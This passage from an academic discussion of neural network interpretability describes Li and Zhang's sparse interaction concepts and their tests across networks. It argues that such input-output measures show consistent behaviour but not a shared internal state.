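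Li and Zhang proposed that real concepts should be few, recur across examples and networks, and push the classification in a consistent direction. They tested this on networks trained on noughts-and-crosses positions, wireless signals, images and three-dimensional shapes. An input with n variables has 2ⁿ possible sets of variables, but only about 20 to 80 sets had a substantial effect on any one example. For a whole category, 30 to 100 sets usually covered more than 60 to 80 per cent of the strong ones. When a set had a strong effect in several examples, it usually pushed the output the same way in more than 80 per cent of them.

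The comparison between networks measured what proportion of the strong sets from one network were also strong in another with different starting weights or a different design. The proportion was between 0.5 and 0.95, and it rose as the sets from the first network were restricted to those with stronger effects. For random selections of the same size, it was usually below 0.05.

The measure responds to what a network has learned. The dictionaries covered much less when Li and Zhang trained networks on wrong labels or noisy inputs. When they recoloured bird photographs so that colour alone revealed the answer, combinations of several image regions had little effect, as expected of a network that relied on colour. They also cite a proof by Ren and colleagues that such sparse concepts emerge, but add that a set with a strong effect is not guaranteed to be a meaningful concept.

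The agreement between networks is less surprising than the comparison with random sets suggests. The formula uses only outputs, so two networks that respond identically to every masked input have exactly the same concepts by this definition. Networks trained on the same task already respond alike to most complete inputs. Agreement on masked inputs shows something more, because those inputs are unlike anything in training, but it is still agreement in behaviour. In noughts and crosses, three noughts in a row would count as a concept in any system that recognised wins correctly. A look-up table with a row for every board, including the partly masked ones, would pass all four tests.

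### Consistency without a location

A consistent effect on the output is not enough for tacit use. Like LIME, Li and Zhang's method uses only inputs and outputs. It can therefore show that a rule such as "green and hand together mean beginner" fits the network's behaviour, but not that a common state guides that behaviour.

Such a state need not be confined to a small or neatly bounded part of the network, and Li and Zhang's effects could help researchers find it by giving them a number to explain. In the imaginary network for "green hand", there might be a state that is active only when both words are visible. If so, switching it off should remove the joint effect of 1.6 and leave the separate effects of 0.1 and 0.2 unchanged. If the 1.6 instead comes from a dozen unconnected mechanisms, each of which handles the phrase in a different kind of sentence, then the network responds to "green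 hand" quite consistently but has no common state for it.
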